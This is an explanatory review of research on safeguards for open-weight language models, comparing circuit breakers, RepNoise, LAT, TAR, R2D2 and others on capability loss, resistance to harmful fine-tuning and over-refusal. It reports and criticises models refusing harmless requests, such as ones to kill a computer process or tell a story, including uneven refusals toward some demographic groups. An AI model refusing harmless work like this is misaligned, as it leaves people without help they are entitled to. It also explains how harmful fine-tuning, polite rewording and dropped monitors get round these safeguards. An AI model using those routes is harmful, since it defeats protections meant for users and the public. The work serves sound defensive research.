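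AntiDote replaces simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network, which reads the model's activations and produces a harmful change to the model's weights in one step. AntiDote trains the model to keep preferring safe answers with that change applied. It then removes the change and trains the model on general-purpose data, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the small loss to this separation of the safety and capability objectives. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TAR also computes its retain loss on the unattacked model. AntiDote adjusts only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can change. It also protects refusals and does not try to remove knowledge, so test scores are less likely to fall.

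The fairer comparison is therefore with the refusal version of TAR, but Tamirisa and colleagues measured that version's decline in conversational ability, while the three AntiDote tests have fixed correct answers and could miss such a decline. The AntiDote result is good evidence that a refusal safeguard can leave factual knowledge and arithmetic almost intact, including in a 27-billion-parameter model. It does not contradict the finding that durably removing knowledge substantially reduces capability.

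Researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere introduced another refusal method, PATCHER, in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They run a longer simulated attack, record the resulting displacement of the weights, and reuse it for many updates. Half of the loss applies to the model with the displacement added and half to the model without it. When the researchers applied all of the loss to the displaced model, the protected model sometimes produced incoherent text. Like the multiplier in TAR, this setting can trade ordinary ability for resistance, although here the damage appeared only near the extreme.

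In the PATCHER experiments, the researchers tested usefulness after fine-tuning the protected models on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, so the results do not isolate the capability cost of the protection itself. When the ordinary examples were general instructions, PATCHER scored 41.9 on MMLU, compared with 35.7 for ordinary refusal training and 27.7 for TAR. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, TAR scored highest at 20.7, followed by PATCHER at 13.7 and ordinary refusal training at 13.3.

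These comparisons have two problems. Booster, one of the rival defences, scored 14.6 on MMLU, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model must often have failed to answer in the required form, so its score reflects more than its knowledge. The researchers also ran TAR with the multiplier λ_TR set to 4, 40 times the 0.1 that Tamirisa and colleagues used for refusal. This difference could easily account for TAR's low MMLU score.

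Self-destructive safeguards delay most of the capability loss until someone tampers with the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* proposes one such method and describes a related one, CTRAP, which trains a model so that simulated harmful fine-tuning makes it produce a fixed token. TAR unintentionally has a similar effect. Where it kept accuracy on hazardous material low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. This leaves a poor model for both attackers and honest users whose fine-tuning data happen to contain forget-set material.

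Li, Wang and colleagues controlled for capability loss by adjusting every protected model in their main comparison until it met their 95 per cent standard, and then compared only resistance. On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, their safeguard held accuracy after an attack to 34.1 per cent, against 65.4 per cent without a safeguard. At first sight this is a better trade-off than TAR, which held accuracy to 35.2 per cent but reduced capability far more.

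However, RMU did almost as well in the same experiment, at 34.8 per cent. In the TAR experiments, tampering had brought RMU back to 64.9 per cent. The two teams used different models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the attacks in the newer experiment were also much milder. A safeguard that only has to withstand mild attacks can leave capability largely intact, so a reported capability loss means little unless the strength of the attacks is also reported.

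The same team also tested whether a safeguard could stop models of up to 9 billion parameters from learning facts about invented authors. They scored how much of the forbidden material a model could reproduce after an attacker had trained it. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the safeguard lowered this score from 90.9 to 45.1 when the attacker trained on the same examples as the defender. When the attacker used different examples about the same authors, the safeguard gave no protection, and the score was 92.9, slightly higher than without it. The protected model kept at least 95 per cent of its usefulness.

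## Experiments on capability loss from representation-level training

Reported capability losses are much smaller for representation-level methods than for TAR. In their inventors' tests, representation rerouting and RepNoise lowered MMLU scores by about a point or less, and LAT lowered them by 2.5 points. But most of these experiments aimed to stop harmful answers rather than remove knowledge, and the protection often fails when someone fine-tunes the model on harmful data.

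### How the three methods change activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced representation rerouting. It needs a set of harmful texts and a retain set of ordinary conversations. The trainer runs each text through the original model and through the copy in training, then compares the activations:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations on harmful text)

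retain loss = distance between new and original activations on retain-set text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations on a harmful text are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96 and the loss is high. If the new ones are (4, −3), the similarity and the loss are both zero, so the loss doesn't push the activations any further.

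Training concentrates first on disrupting harmful activations, then gives more weight to preserving harmless ones. For Llama-3-8B, the multiplier on the rerouting loss starts near 10 and the one on the retain loss near zero. By the last of the 150 steps, both are 5. Because Llama-3 already refused many harmful requests, the team added examples of refusals to the retain set. Without them, the model resisted hostile prompts better but lost more capability.

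RepNoise has three terms, which Rosati and colleagues combine as

total loss = retain loss + α × noise loss − β × prediction loss on harmful text

The retain loss is ordinary next-token prediction on harmless text, and the minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Activations identical to such noise would contain no information about the text for later fine-tuning to build on. The method has to change the model's early layers to work. When the team kept the first ten layers fixed, the protected model did no better than an unprotected one in the stronger fine-tuning tests.

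LAT does not specify what the activations should become. In the targeted version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed, each example for refusal training contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the disturbance δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely when added to the activations.
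2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the refusal even with δ added.

Earlier, untargeted versions looked for any disturbance that spoiled the model's good behaviour. In the refusal experiments, the team disturbed the embeddings (the numbers that represent the input before the first layer) and the activations at four layers. To protect Llama-3's ordinary abilities, they penalised changes in its predictions on harmless conversations.

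### Losses in the inventors' own tests

The table shows Zou and colleagues' results. The first six rows are percentages of correct answers, and the Open LLM average is their mean. ARC covers school science, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Winogrande tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | R2D2 |
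|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| ARC | 62.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 45.5 |
| Winogrande | 75.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 38.1 |
| Open LLM average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
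| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |

Rerouting lowered the Open LLM average by half a point on Llama-3 and left it unchanged on Mistral. It also cut the average success rate of hostile prompts from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on Llama-3 and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent on Mistral. The only sizeable loss in both models was on HellaSwag, where scores fell by 1.8 and 2.2 points. The other changes were smaller and went in both directions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, which has no obvious connection with harm, so rerouting may do slight general damage that doesn't show in the average.

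RepNoise lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's MMLU score from 0.46 to 0.45. The largest loss was on an easier version of ARC, from 0.74 to 0.72, while the Winogrande score did not change. Rosati and colleagues round to two decimal places, so the MMLU loss could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points. The results still rule out a loss on the scale of TAR's.

The capability loss was clearer with LAT. Llama-3-8B scored 0.638 on MMLU before any further training, 0.639 after plain refusal training and 0.613 with LAT. The standard error over three training runs was 0.009, so the 2.6-point gap between the two trained models is nearly three standard errors and probably real. On a single-turn version of MT-Bench, the LAT model scored 0.829 and the refusal-trained one 0.836, a difference well within the error. Sheshadri and colleagues had no Llama-3 model trained with disturbed embeddings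 alone, so LAT's share of the MMLU loss can't be separated from that of the embedding disturbance.

Their other experiments isolate the effect of LAT better. Adding it to RMU lowered MMLU by a further 1.2 points and AGIEval, a set of questions from human entrance and licensing exams, by 2.1. When the team made Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books, LAT lowered MMLU from 0.456 to 0.439. When they removed hidden triggers for bad behaviour, LAT lowered scores by less than one point. With gradient ascent, a cruder unlearning method, LAT improved general performance. LAT therefore seems to usually lower scores by one or two points, and the effect depends on the method it accompanies.

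### R2D2 and Cygnet

R2D2, which was trained on hostile inputs, scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, 1.6 points below the refusal-trained Mistral model's 7.60, whereas rerouting lowered the score by less than 0.1. R2D2's lower score cannot be attributed to training on hostile inputs alone, because R2D2 did not start from that Mistral model. Its developers gave it only supervised fine-tuning, and *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a version of Zephyr-7B. Zephyr and the Mistral chat model share an ancestor but had different conversational training.

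The individual scores point to the same problem. R2D2 did better than the Mistral chat model on MMLU and Winogrande, and TruthfulQA alone accounts for most of the gap in the Open LLM average. That pattern would be unlikely if the safeguard had damaged the model generally. Zou and colleagues also describe R2D2's decline on MT-Bench as a little over 8 per cent, although a fall from 7.60 to 6.00 is 21 per cent. A decline of 8 per cent would imply a starting score of about 6.5, so R2D2's training may have lowered its score by closer to half a point.

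Sheshadri and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying both R2D2 and LAT to Llama-2-7B-chat. LAT did better on two of the three measures of general performance. This supports the view that R2D2 reduces capability more than representation-level training does, though the difference is much smaller than in the Mistral figures.

Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that includes circuit breakers, outscores the original by 3.1 points on the Open LLM average. However, Zou and colleagues built it by combining rerouting with other methods of controlling representations, and this other training must have contributed most or all of the improvement. Rerouting alone left TruthfulQA unchanged at 51.7, while Cygnet scored 60.0, its largest gain. Rerouting alone also lowered HellaSwag, which Cygnet raised by 4.0 points. The fair baseline would be a model with the same additional training and no rerouting.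 Without that baseline, Cygnet's scores show that a model can have circuit breakers and still improve, but rerouting could have made the improvement smaller.

### Retests and newer methods

Later teams have compared rerouting with their own methods, so they had no incentive to understate its costs. Yousefpour and colleagues trained several safeguards on the same general collection of harmful and harmless conversations and averaged the scores from eight capability tests, with the MT-Bench score multiplied by ten.

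| Safeguard | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 59.2 |
| Rerouting | 66.6 | 59.0 |
| RepBend | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| RMU | 54.8 | 47.3 |

Rerouting again lowered scores by about half a point or less. The versions Zou and colleagues had published scored 66.5 and 58.9, almost as high as the retrained ones.

RepBend, the team's own method, keeps activations on safe text near their original values and pushes those on unsafe text away. It also draws activations for different unsafe prompts together, so that the model refuses consistently, and penalises changes in the model's predictions on safe text. RepBend resisted hostile prompts better than rerouting but lowered capability by 1.2 points on Llama-3 and 1.5 on Mistral. One possible reason is that RepBend rewards any increase in distance from the original harmful activations, whereas the rerouting loss stops pushing once the activations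 are at a right angle to the originals. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, RepBend lowered MMLU from 79.6 to 78.9 and raised MT-Bench from 8.71 to 9.14.

Other newer methods concentrate on requests that look dangerous but are harmless. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that the rerouting loss contains nothing to separate benign activations from harmful ones. Its alternative for harmful text is

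loss = max(0, distance to a target − distance to the original + margin)

The loss reaches zero only when the new activations are closer to the target than to their original position by at least the margin. A matching loss applies to benign text. Rerouting and RepBend are simplified special cases of this formula.

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two rerouting losses and adds a third, which pushes the activations for refusals to a right angle with those for harmless requests that look suspicious. Its effect on capability is hard to distinguish from that of rerouting. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.9 with X-Boundary and to 67.7 with rerouting. The extra loss mainly reduces refusals of harmless requests.

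In the same experiments, rerouting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score by 0.4 points and slightly raised its mathematics and programming scores, which suggests that the capability loss does not grow with model size, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Widening the harmful training data to include multi-turn conversations increased the MMLU loss on Llama-3-8B from 0.2 to 0.6 points, but made no real difference on Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

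### Why acting on activations might cost less

Zou and colleagues argue that a defence based on input text has to cover the many ways of phrasing a hostile prompt, and that making it more robust usually reduces the model's capability further. The internal process that produces a harmful answer should be much the same whatever the prompt, so rerouting needs good examples only of harmful output and can leave the model's handling of most inputs unchanged.

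The retain loss may also help preserve capability. It penalizes changes to thousands of internal values at every token, whereas a loss on output text corrects the model's prediction of the next token. The change to the model is also small, because Zou and colleagues train a limited set of added weights for 150 steps and leave the original weights fixed.

Lu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by applying rerouting and two output-based methods to the same models. On Llama-3-8B, the score for school mathematics fell from 79.1 to 76.2 with supervised fine-tuning on refusals and to 75.6 with DPO, but only to 78.5 with rerouting. However, rerouting did slightly worse than both on MMLU, and on the two Qwen models DPO preserved mathematics at least as well. The training data also differed between methods. Training on activations may therefore preserve capability better than training on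 outputs, but any advantage is modest and varies between models.

Training that acts on activations can also reduce capability substantially. RMU, which pushes a model's activations for unwanted text towards a fixed random direction, lowered average capability by about 12 points in tests by Yousefpour and colleagues. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 4.01. Tamirisa and colleagues had found far smaller losses when they used RMU for its original purpose, unlearning a narrow hazard. Yousefpour and colleagues used it against harmful requests in general, and they may have tuned it less carefully than their own method. Random mapping, the first stage of TAR, also acts on representations and substantially reduces capability.

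The exact loss function and the choice of training data seem to matter more than whether the method works on activations or text. Rerouting is also an easier task than unlearning, because its harmful examples are requests and compliant answers, which have little in common with exam questions. This difference in aim must account for part of the gap in capability loss between rerouting and TAR's unlearning models.

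### Abilities that the standard tests miss

Most of the tests consist of short, self-contained questions. MMLU counts a single letter as the answer, so it can't detect a safeguard that interferes partway through a long answer. This matters for rerouting because it can fail by producing incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend may also produce gibberish in some cases. The mathematics and programming tests require longer answers, and their stable scores are reassuring for ordinary subjects.

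Reasoning models, which write out thousands of words of working before they answer, are a harder test. Lu and colleagues applied rerouting to two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the Llama-based model fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent and the Qwen-based one from 53.3 to 46.7 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell by 3.0 and 2.0 points respectively. Programming scores changed by less than a point.

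AIME has only 30 questions, so those falls amount to one question for the first model and two for the second. The GPQA changes also come from a handful of questions, although all four scores fell. More worryingly, rerouting made the models only slightly safer. The Llama-based model complied with 52.8 per cent of direct harmful requests after rerouting, compared with 55.4 per cent before. X-Boundary reduced this to 13.3 per cent with no loss on AIME or GPQA, so representation-level training probably does not always cause these problems. However, it shortened the Llama-based model's average answer on AIME from about 15,700 tokens to 13,300, which the team thinks could affect reasoning indirectly. The Qwen-based model's answers became longer.

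For tool use, Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls software functions correctly. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 74.8 to 76.0, whereas a prompt telling the model to behave safely lowered it to 72.0. The team had added ordinary function calls to the retain set, so the model received extra practice at the tested skill. Suitable retain data can therefore protect tool use, but a developer who left it out might see a loss. The benchmark also tests individual calls, which are much easier to get right than a task that needs dozens of them.

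The same approach worked for a model that reads images. With image conversations in the retain set, rerouting lowered its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, from 34.7 to 34.2 and barely changed its score for chatting about images.

These experiments cover long, harmless conversations less thoroughly. Zou and colleagues concentrate on single-turn exchanges, and Sheshadri and colleagues shortened MT-Bench to one turn. Lu and colleagues used multi-turn conversations to test resistance to attack, but tested capability with single questions. If a user discusses an overdose case with a model for an hour, the conversation might accumulate enough sensitive material to disturb the model's later answers, and none of these scores would reflect that.

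The theory of entanglement predicts the most damage on expert questions close to a harmful subject. GPQA includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, but its overall score combines them with physics. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on moral judgements and social stereotypes, where scores changed by only one point, but neither requires technical expertise. The MMLU average is also inconclusive, because rerouting's loss of 0.6 points on Llama-3 could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few subjects such as virology and computer security.

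### Small costs and weak protection against fine-tuning

On these figures, rerouting is worthwhile for a model whose weights stay private, since it blocks most hostile prompts and lowers capability by about half a point. An open-weight model's safeguard also has to withstand fine-tuning. Rerouting failed to do so in later tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, where tampering left the rerouted Llama-3 less safe than the ordinary refusal-trained model. The refusal version of TAR held up somewhat better, but it lost many times more on MT-Bench than rerouting did.

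The newer methods have not removed this weakness. Yousefpour and colleagues found that models trained with RepBend relearn harmful behaviour when fine-tuned on unsafe data. LAT makes unlearning somewhat harder to reverse. Brief retraining on the forgotten material restored an average of 74.7 per cent of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9 per cent with it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that untargeted LAT did not make it harder to remove Llama-2's refusals by altering the model's activations.

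RepNoise comes closest to combining a small capability loss with durable protection. In Rosati and colleagues' main fine-tuning tests, it kept harmfulness scores at or below 0.13, while the unprotected model usually scored above 0.7. But they also report that it fails against stronger fine-tuning and against harmful data from a different collection. Its loss of about one point on MMLU therefore comes with resistance only to attacks that resemble the training data. A version that also resisted unfamiliar data might lose more capability.

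Developers of closed models can also block harmful answers without changing the model's weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the model's activations as it writes and stop the answer if the activations look harmful. On Llama-3, the classifier lowered the average success rate of five kinds of hostile prompt from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for rerouting, although the attackers did not try to deceive the classifier. Such a monitor can't reduce the quality of answers it lets through, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

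## Tests of how often protected models refuse harmless requests

Standard capability tests can miss refusals. The usual MMLU score depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, so a model can score well on questions it would refuse in conversation. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal separately, by sending a model harmless requests and counting refusals. The increases they report range from almost nothing with LAT to about 17 percentage points with RepNoise, but the tests differ too much in difficulty to rank the methods.

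### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, which often sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. It includes the unsafe prompts because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. One safe prompt is a question about how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a computer program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports an audit of 21 open-weight models in which Llama-2 refused this question on the grounds that it could not help anyone harm a living being.

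OR-Bench also contains harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. In one, a user asks for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and Llama-3-8B refuses. A model's over-refusal rate can differ widely between OR-Bench and XSTest. Llama-3-8B had a rate of 11.1 per cent on OR-Bench and 4.2 per cent on XSTest, while Teuken-7B, a European model, had 4.6 per cent on OR-Bench and 11.1 per cent on XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided their XSTest counts by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones, since 19 out of 450 is 4.22 per cent and no whole number out of 250 gives that figure. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6 per cent.

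Both sets concentrate on hard cases, so they overstate how often a model would refuse an ordinary user. Samples of real requests give a better estimate. Zou and colleagues used 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Excluding toxic requests probably also removed some harmless ones on sensitive subjects, where a safeguard is most likely to interfere.

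Researchers can also test for refusals on ordinary exams, where declining to answer is plainly a mistake. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) gave models 5,700 MMLU questions in a normal chat format. Exams can reveal problems that XSTest misses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens text for harmful content, and found that it wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of XSTest prompts but 13.2 per cent of MMLU questions.

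### What a phrase count misses

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Sheshadri and colleagues did this in their LAT experiments, and Xhonneux and colleagues used the single keyword "Sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded differently and may count a helpful answer, such as a draft letter of apology, as a refusal. It also handles partial refusals badly, because an answer that gives some of the information must count as either a refusal or a success.

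Rerouted models may produce gibberish where another model would refuse. Gibberish is as useless to the user as a refusal, but a phrase count records it as an answer because it contains no stock refusal phrase. To catch these failures, Zou and colleagues also checked the perplexity of the rerouted models' answers, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is usually high for gibberish.

Some newer tests use a second language model to classify the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two such judges from different developers, and the over-refusal rates from the two were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990). But the only labels available were refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Gibberish fits none of these, so a judge might well record it as safe compliance, which would make a rerouted model look more helpful than it is.

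### Before-and-after results

The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that models refused before and after safeguard training. The last row also counts partial refusals, in which a model gives some help but also, for example, raises an ethical concern.

| Safeguard | Model | Harmless requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Llama-3-8B | Written by GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LAT | Llama-2-7B | Written by GPT-4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
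| R2D2 | Llama-2-7B | Written by GPT-4 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Rerouting | Mistral-7B | WildChat | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Rerouting | Llama-3-8B | WildChat | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| RepNoise, full refusals | Llama-2-7B | XSTest | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| RepNoise, full and partial refusals | Llama-2-7B | XSTest | 11.9 | 28.6 |

LAT has the smallest increases in over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. With LAT, the share of these requests answered fell from 1.000 to 0.998 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.976 to 0.962 on Llama-2-7B. The fall on Llama-2 is smaller than the standard error of 0.016, so LAT may not have increased over-refusal. Plain refusal training gave a lower share, 0.936, but with a standard error of 0.035.

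The LAT result is good evidence against a large increase in over-refusal, but these requests were probably too easy to reveal a moderate one. The original Llama-3-8B answered all of them, whereas it refused about one in nine harmless OR-Bench prompts in the audit.

With rerouting, the number of refusals among the 500 WildChat requests rose from 10 to 17 on Mistral and from 11 to 31 on Llama-3. The increase on Mistral could easily be chance. The increase on Llama-3 is about three standard errors and probably real, and for most users it is likely to matter more than the half-point rerouting took off the model's average capability score. The rerouted models, at 3.4 and 6.2 per cent, still refused far fewer of these requests than some other models of the time. R2D2 refused 10.6 per cent, and Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 per cent.

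Replacing rerouting with a classifier that monitors activations would still have blocked some harmless answers. Zou and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to stop about as many harmless WildChat answers as rerouting did, 3.6 per cent on Mistral and 6.2 per cent on Llama-3. With those thresholds, the classifiers blocked somewhat fewer attacks overall than rerouting did.

XSTest is not an independent test of circuit breakers because the team included it in the retain set, so training directly discouraged new refusals of its prompts. A good score might mean only that the model still handles those prompts well. The same problem applies to anyone who runs XSTest on the published rerouted models or uses it to compare them with RepNoise. WildChat is a fairer test because it was not in the retain set, although its figures come from the method's inventors.

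### RepNoise and partial refusals

With RepNoise, the share of safe prompts that the model answered properly fell from 88.1 to 71.4 per cent. Most of that drop came from partial refusals, which rose from 4.0 to 17.3 per cent; full refusals rose by only 3.3 points. Rosati and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as "small but significant", which fits the full refusals but not the partial ones.

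On the unsafe prompts, full compliance fell from 8.1 to 4.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. RepNoise made the model noticeably less helpful before any tampering, with little sign of a safety benefit at that stage. It is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and XSTest doesn't measure that resistance, so a developer would have to weigh the loss of helpfulness against that protection.

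The percentages also suggest that the team scored only some of the answers, since they match totals of 151 safe prompts for the original model and 133 for the protected one, not the full 250. With samples of that size, chance could explain the rise in full refusals, so the evidence for over-refusal comes mainly from partial refusals. If the missing answers included many that were garbled or hard to classify, the published figures could understate the effect.

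### R2D2 and the wording of requests

R2D2 is the clearest case of a safeguard that leads a model to refuse ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused 308 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, or 5.4 per cent. Zephyr-7B and the Mistral chat model refused none. Neither is exactly the model R2D2 was trained from, but models so rarely refuse exam questions that the safeguard training very likely caused the refusals.

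The team also wrote 40 simple requests, such as asking for a story or a chocolate cake recipe, and R2D2 answered only 42.5 per cent of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to treat commands as a sign of danger. The same reliance on phrasing weakened its protection, because some harmful requests got past the safeguard when they were worded politely.

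A developer who tested R2D2 only on MMLU without the chat format would miss this failure. When the team ran the test that way, R2D2 scored 61.7, slightly above Zephyr-7B's 60.3.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their own method, CAT, which disturbs the embeddings of a model's input during training. CAT produced 217 refusals on MMLU with Zephyr-7B, 20 each with Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, and 5 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. None of the four models had refused any questions before training. Refusal rates also vary with R2D2. Llama-2-7B trained with R2D2 still answered 93.8 per cent of the harmless requests in the LAT experiments, where a different team chose the prompts. It is therefore risky to apply an over-refusal rate measured with one combination of method, model and prompts to another.

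### The deep alignment baseline

Over-refusal can also come from safety training on output text. Deep alignment trains a model on harmful answers that break off into a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway through. Zhang and colleagues used deep alignment as a baseline for their own method and report that it substantially increased over-refusal, with the trained models often refusing at least 10% of benign queries.

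Their detailed results for Gemma-2-9B are less alarming. The refusal rate on XSTest was 12.8 per cent with deep alignment, compared with 14.0 per cent for the original model. On seven ordinary tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, the deeply aligned model refused between 0 and 2 per cent of questions, almost the same as the original.

These numbers are somewhat ambiguous because the paper also describes its measure for deep alignment as the increase over the original model. If 12.8 per cent is an increase, the total would be nearly 27 per cent. However, the table labels it as a rate, and the close match with the original on the other tests makes that reading more likely. If it is a rate, the evidence for a substantial increase rests on the study's other deeply aligned model, a version of Llama-2-7B, for which Zhang and colleagues report more over-refusal.

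The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to check the activations during an answer. Its rate on XSTest looks much better, at 0.4 per cent, but this counts only harmless answers that the classifier flagged. The underlying Gemma model refuses 14.0 per cent of the prompts by itself, so users would still get those refusals.

### Comparisons between models

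The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas seems at first to show that safety and over-refusal have little to do with each other. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts, was −0.032. Some of the OR-Bench results behind it are striking:

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer (%) |
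|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen-2.5-7B is good evidence that a model can block harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, at least when nobody is trying hard to get around its safeguards. Airavata, an Indian model, shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

The correlation is fragile, though, because a single extreme value can dominate a correlation among 21 models, and Airavata's over-refusal rate is more than three times the next highest. Recalculating the correlation from the published OR-Bench rates without Airavata gives about −0.40. This suggests that models that refuse more harmless requests do tend to comply with fewer harmful ones, although a correlation of this size among 20 models could be due to chance.

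Even a firm result across models would not show what one method does to one model. The models in the audit also differ in size, training data and developer policy, and any of these differences could hide the effect of a safeguard. In the circuit-breaker experiments, for example, Mistral and Llama-3 refused almost the same share of harmless WildChat requests before rerouting, 2.0 and 2.2 per cent, yet they complied with 57.8 and 12.4 per cent of direct harmful requests. After rerouting, harmful compliance fell to 4.9 per cent on Mistral and 1.2 per cent on Llama-3. Both models also refused more harmless requests, although the increase on Mistral was slight.

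A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs this kind of before-and-after comparison. The audit is more useful for showing what is achievable. If a model with a safeguard refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests, the Qwen result suggests that better training could probably reduce the figure.

### Whether better retain data removes the problem

Adding more ordinary conversation to the training data does not seem to be enough to stop models from refusing harmless requests. R2D2 and CAT both used seven examples from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, for every harmful example, but the resulting models still refused exam questions. UltraChat probably contains few requests that resemble the harmful examples in wording or subject, so a model can learn to answer every request in it and still refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

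Retain data closer to the boundary should help more. Zou and colleagues included such data from XSTest, yet Llama-3's refusals on WildChat still nearly tripled. They might have risen further without XSTest, but the published comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the other retain data. Llama-3's retain set also contained examples of refusals, which could have made the model more cautious and might partly explain why its over-refusal increased more than Mistral's.

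The form of the loss also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a second method, CAPO, which uses no retain data and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original predictions. Phi-3-mini answered 97.5 per cent of the 40 simple requests before training, 90 per cent after CAPO and 65 per cent after CAT. They also found that the term in CAT that pushes the model away from harmful answers could dominate training, after which the model stopped answering benign requests, so they capped that term. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise got better results by penalising changes to the model's predictions than by adding training on UltraChat.

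Better data and losses can therefore probably remove much of the over-refusal. Over-refusal from ordinary safety training has already fallen. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.7 per cent of harmless OR-Bench prompts, a third of Llama-3-8B's rate, while compliance with harmful requests rose only from 0.30 to 0.46 per cent. But a developer who trains on every available over-refusal test has none left to check the result, so some harmless prompts have to stay out of training.

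### Who receives the extra refusals

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of the effect on people whose work brings them close to the forbidden subjects. Rerouting added 20 refusals to the 500 WildChat requests on Llama-3, an average of one in 25. If, for example, 25 of the requests concerned infections, poisons or computer security, and all 20 new refusals fell among them, people asking about those subjects would lose 80 per cent of their answers.

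The real distribution is probably somewhere in between, with virologists, toxicologists and security analysts among those who lose the most. The prompt sets above don't measure this directly because their results aren't broken down by profession. A test for these users would need questions from their daily work and experts to judge whether each answer was complete enough to use.

The audit does show that over-refusal can affect other groups unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 per cent of benign prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, although the safeguard was presumably meant to protect people from abuse.

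Some users can get around a mistaken refusal by rewording the request, as with R2D2. This is harder when the model outputs gibberish, which gives no hint of what went wrong. Users of an ordinary open-weight model can also fine-tune it until it answers the questions they need. A safeguard designed to preserve refusals could make that harder, for mistaken refusals as well as justified ones.

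## Experiments on fine-tuning protected models for legitimate uses

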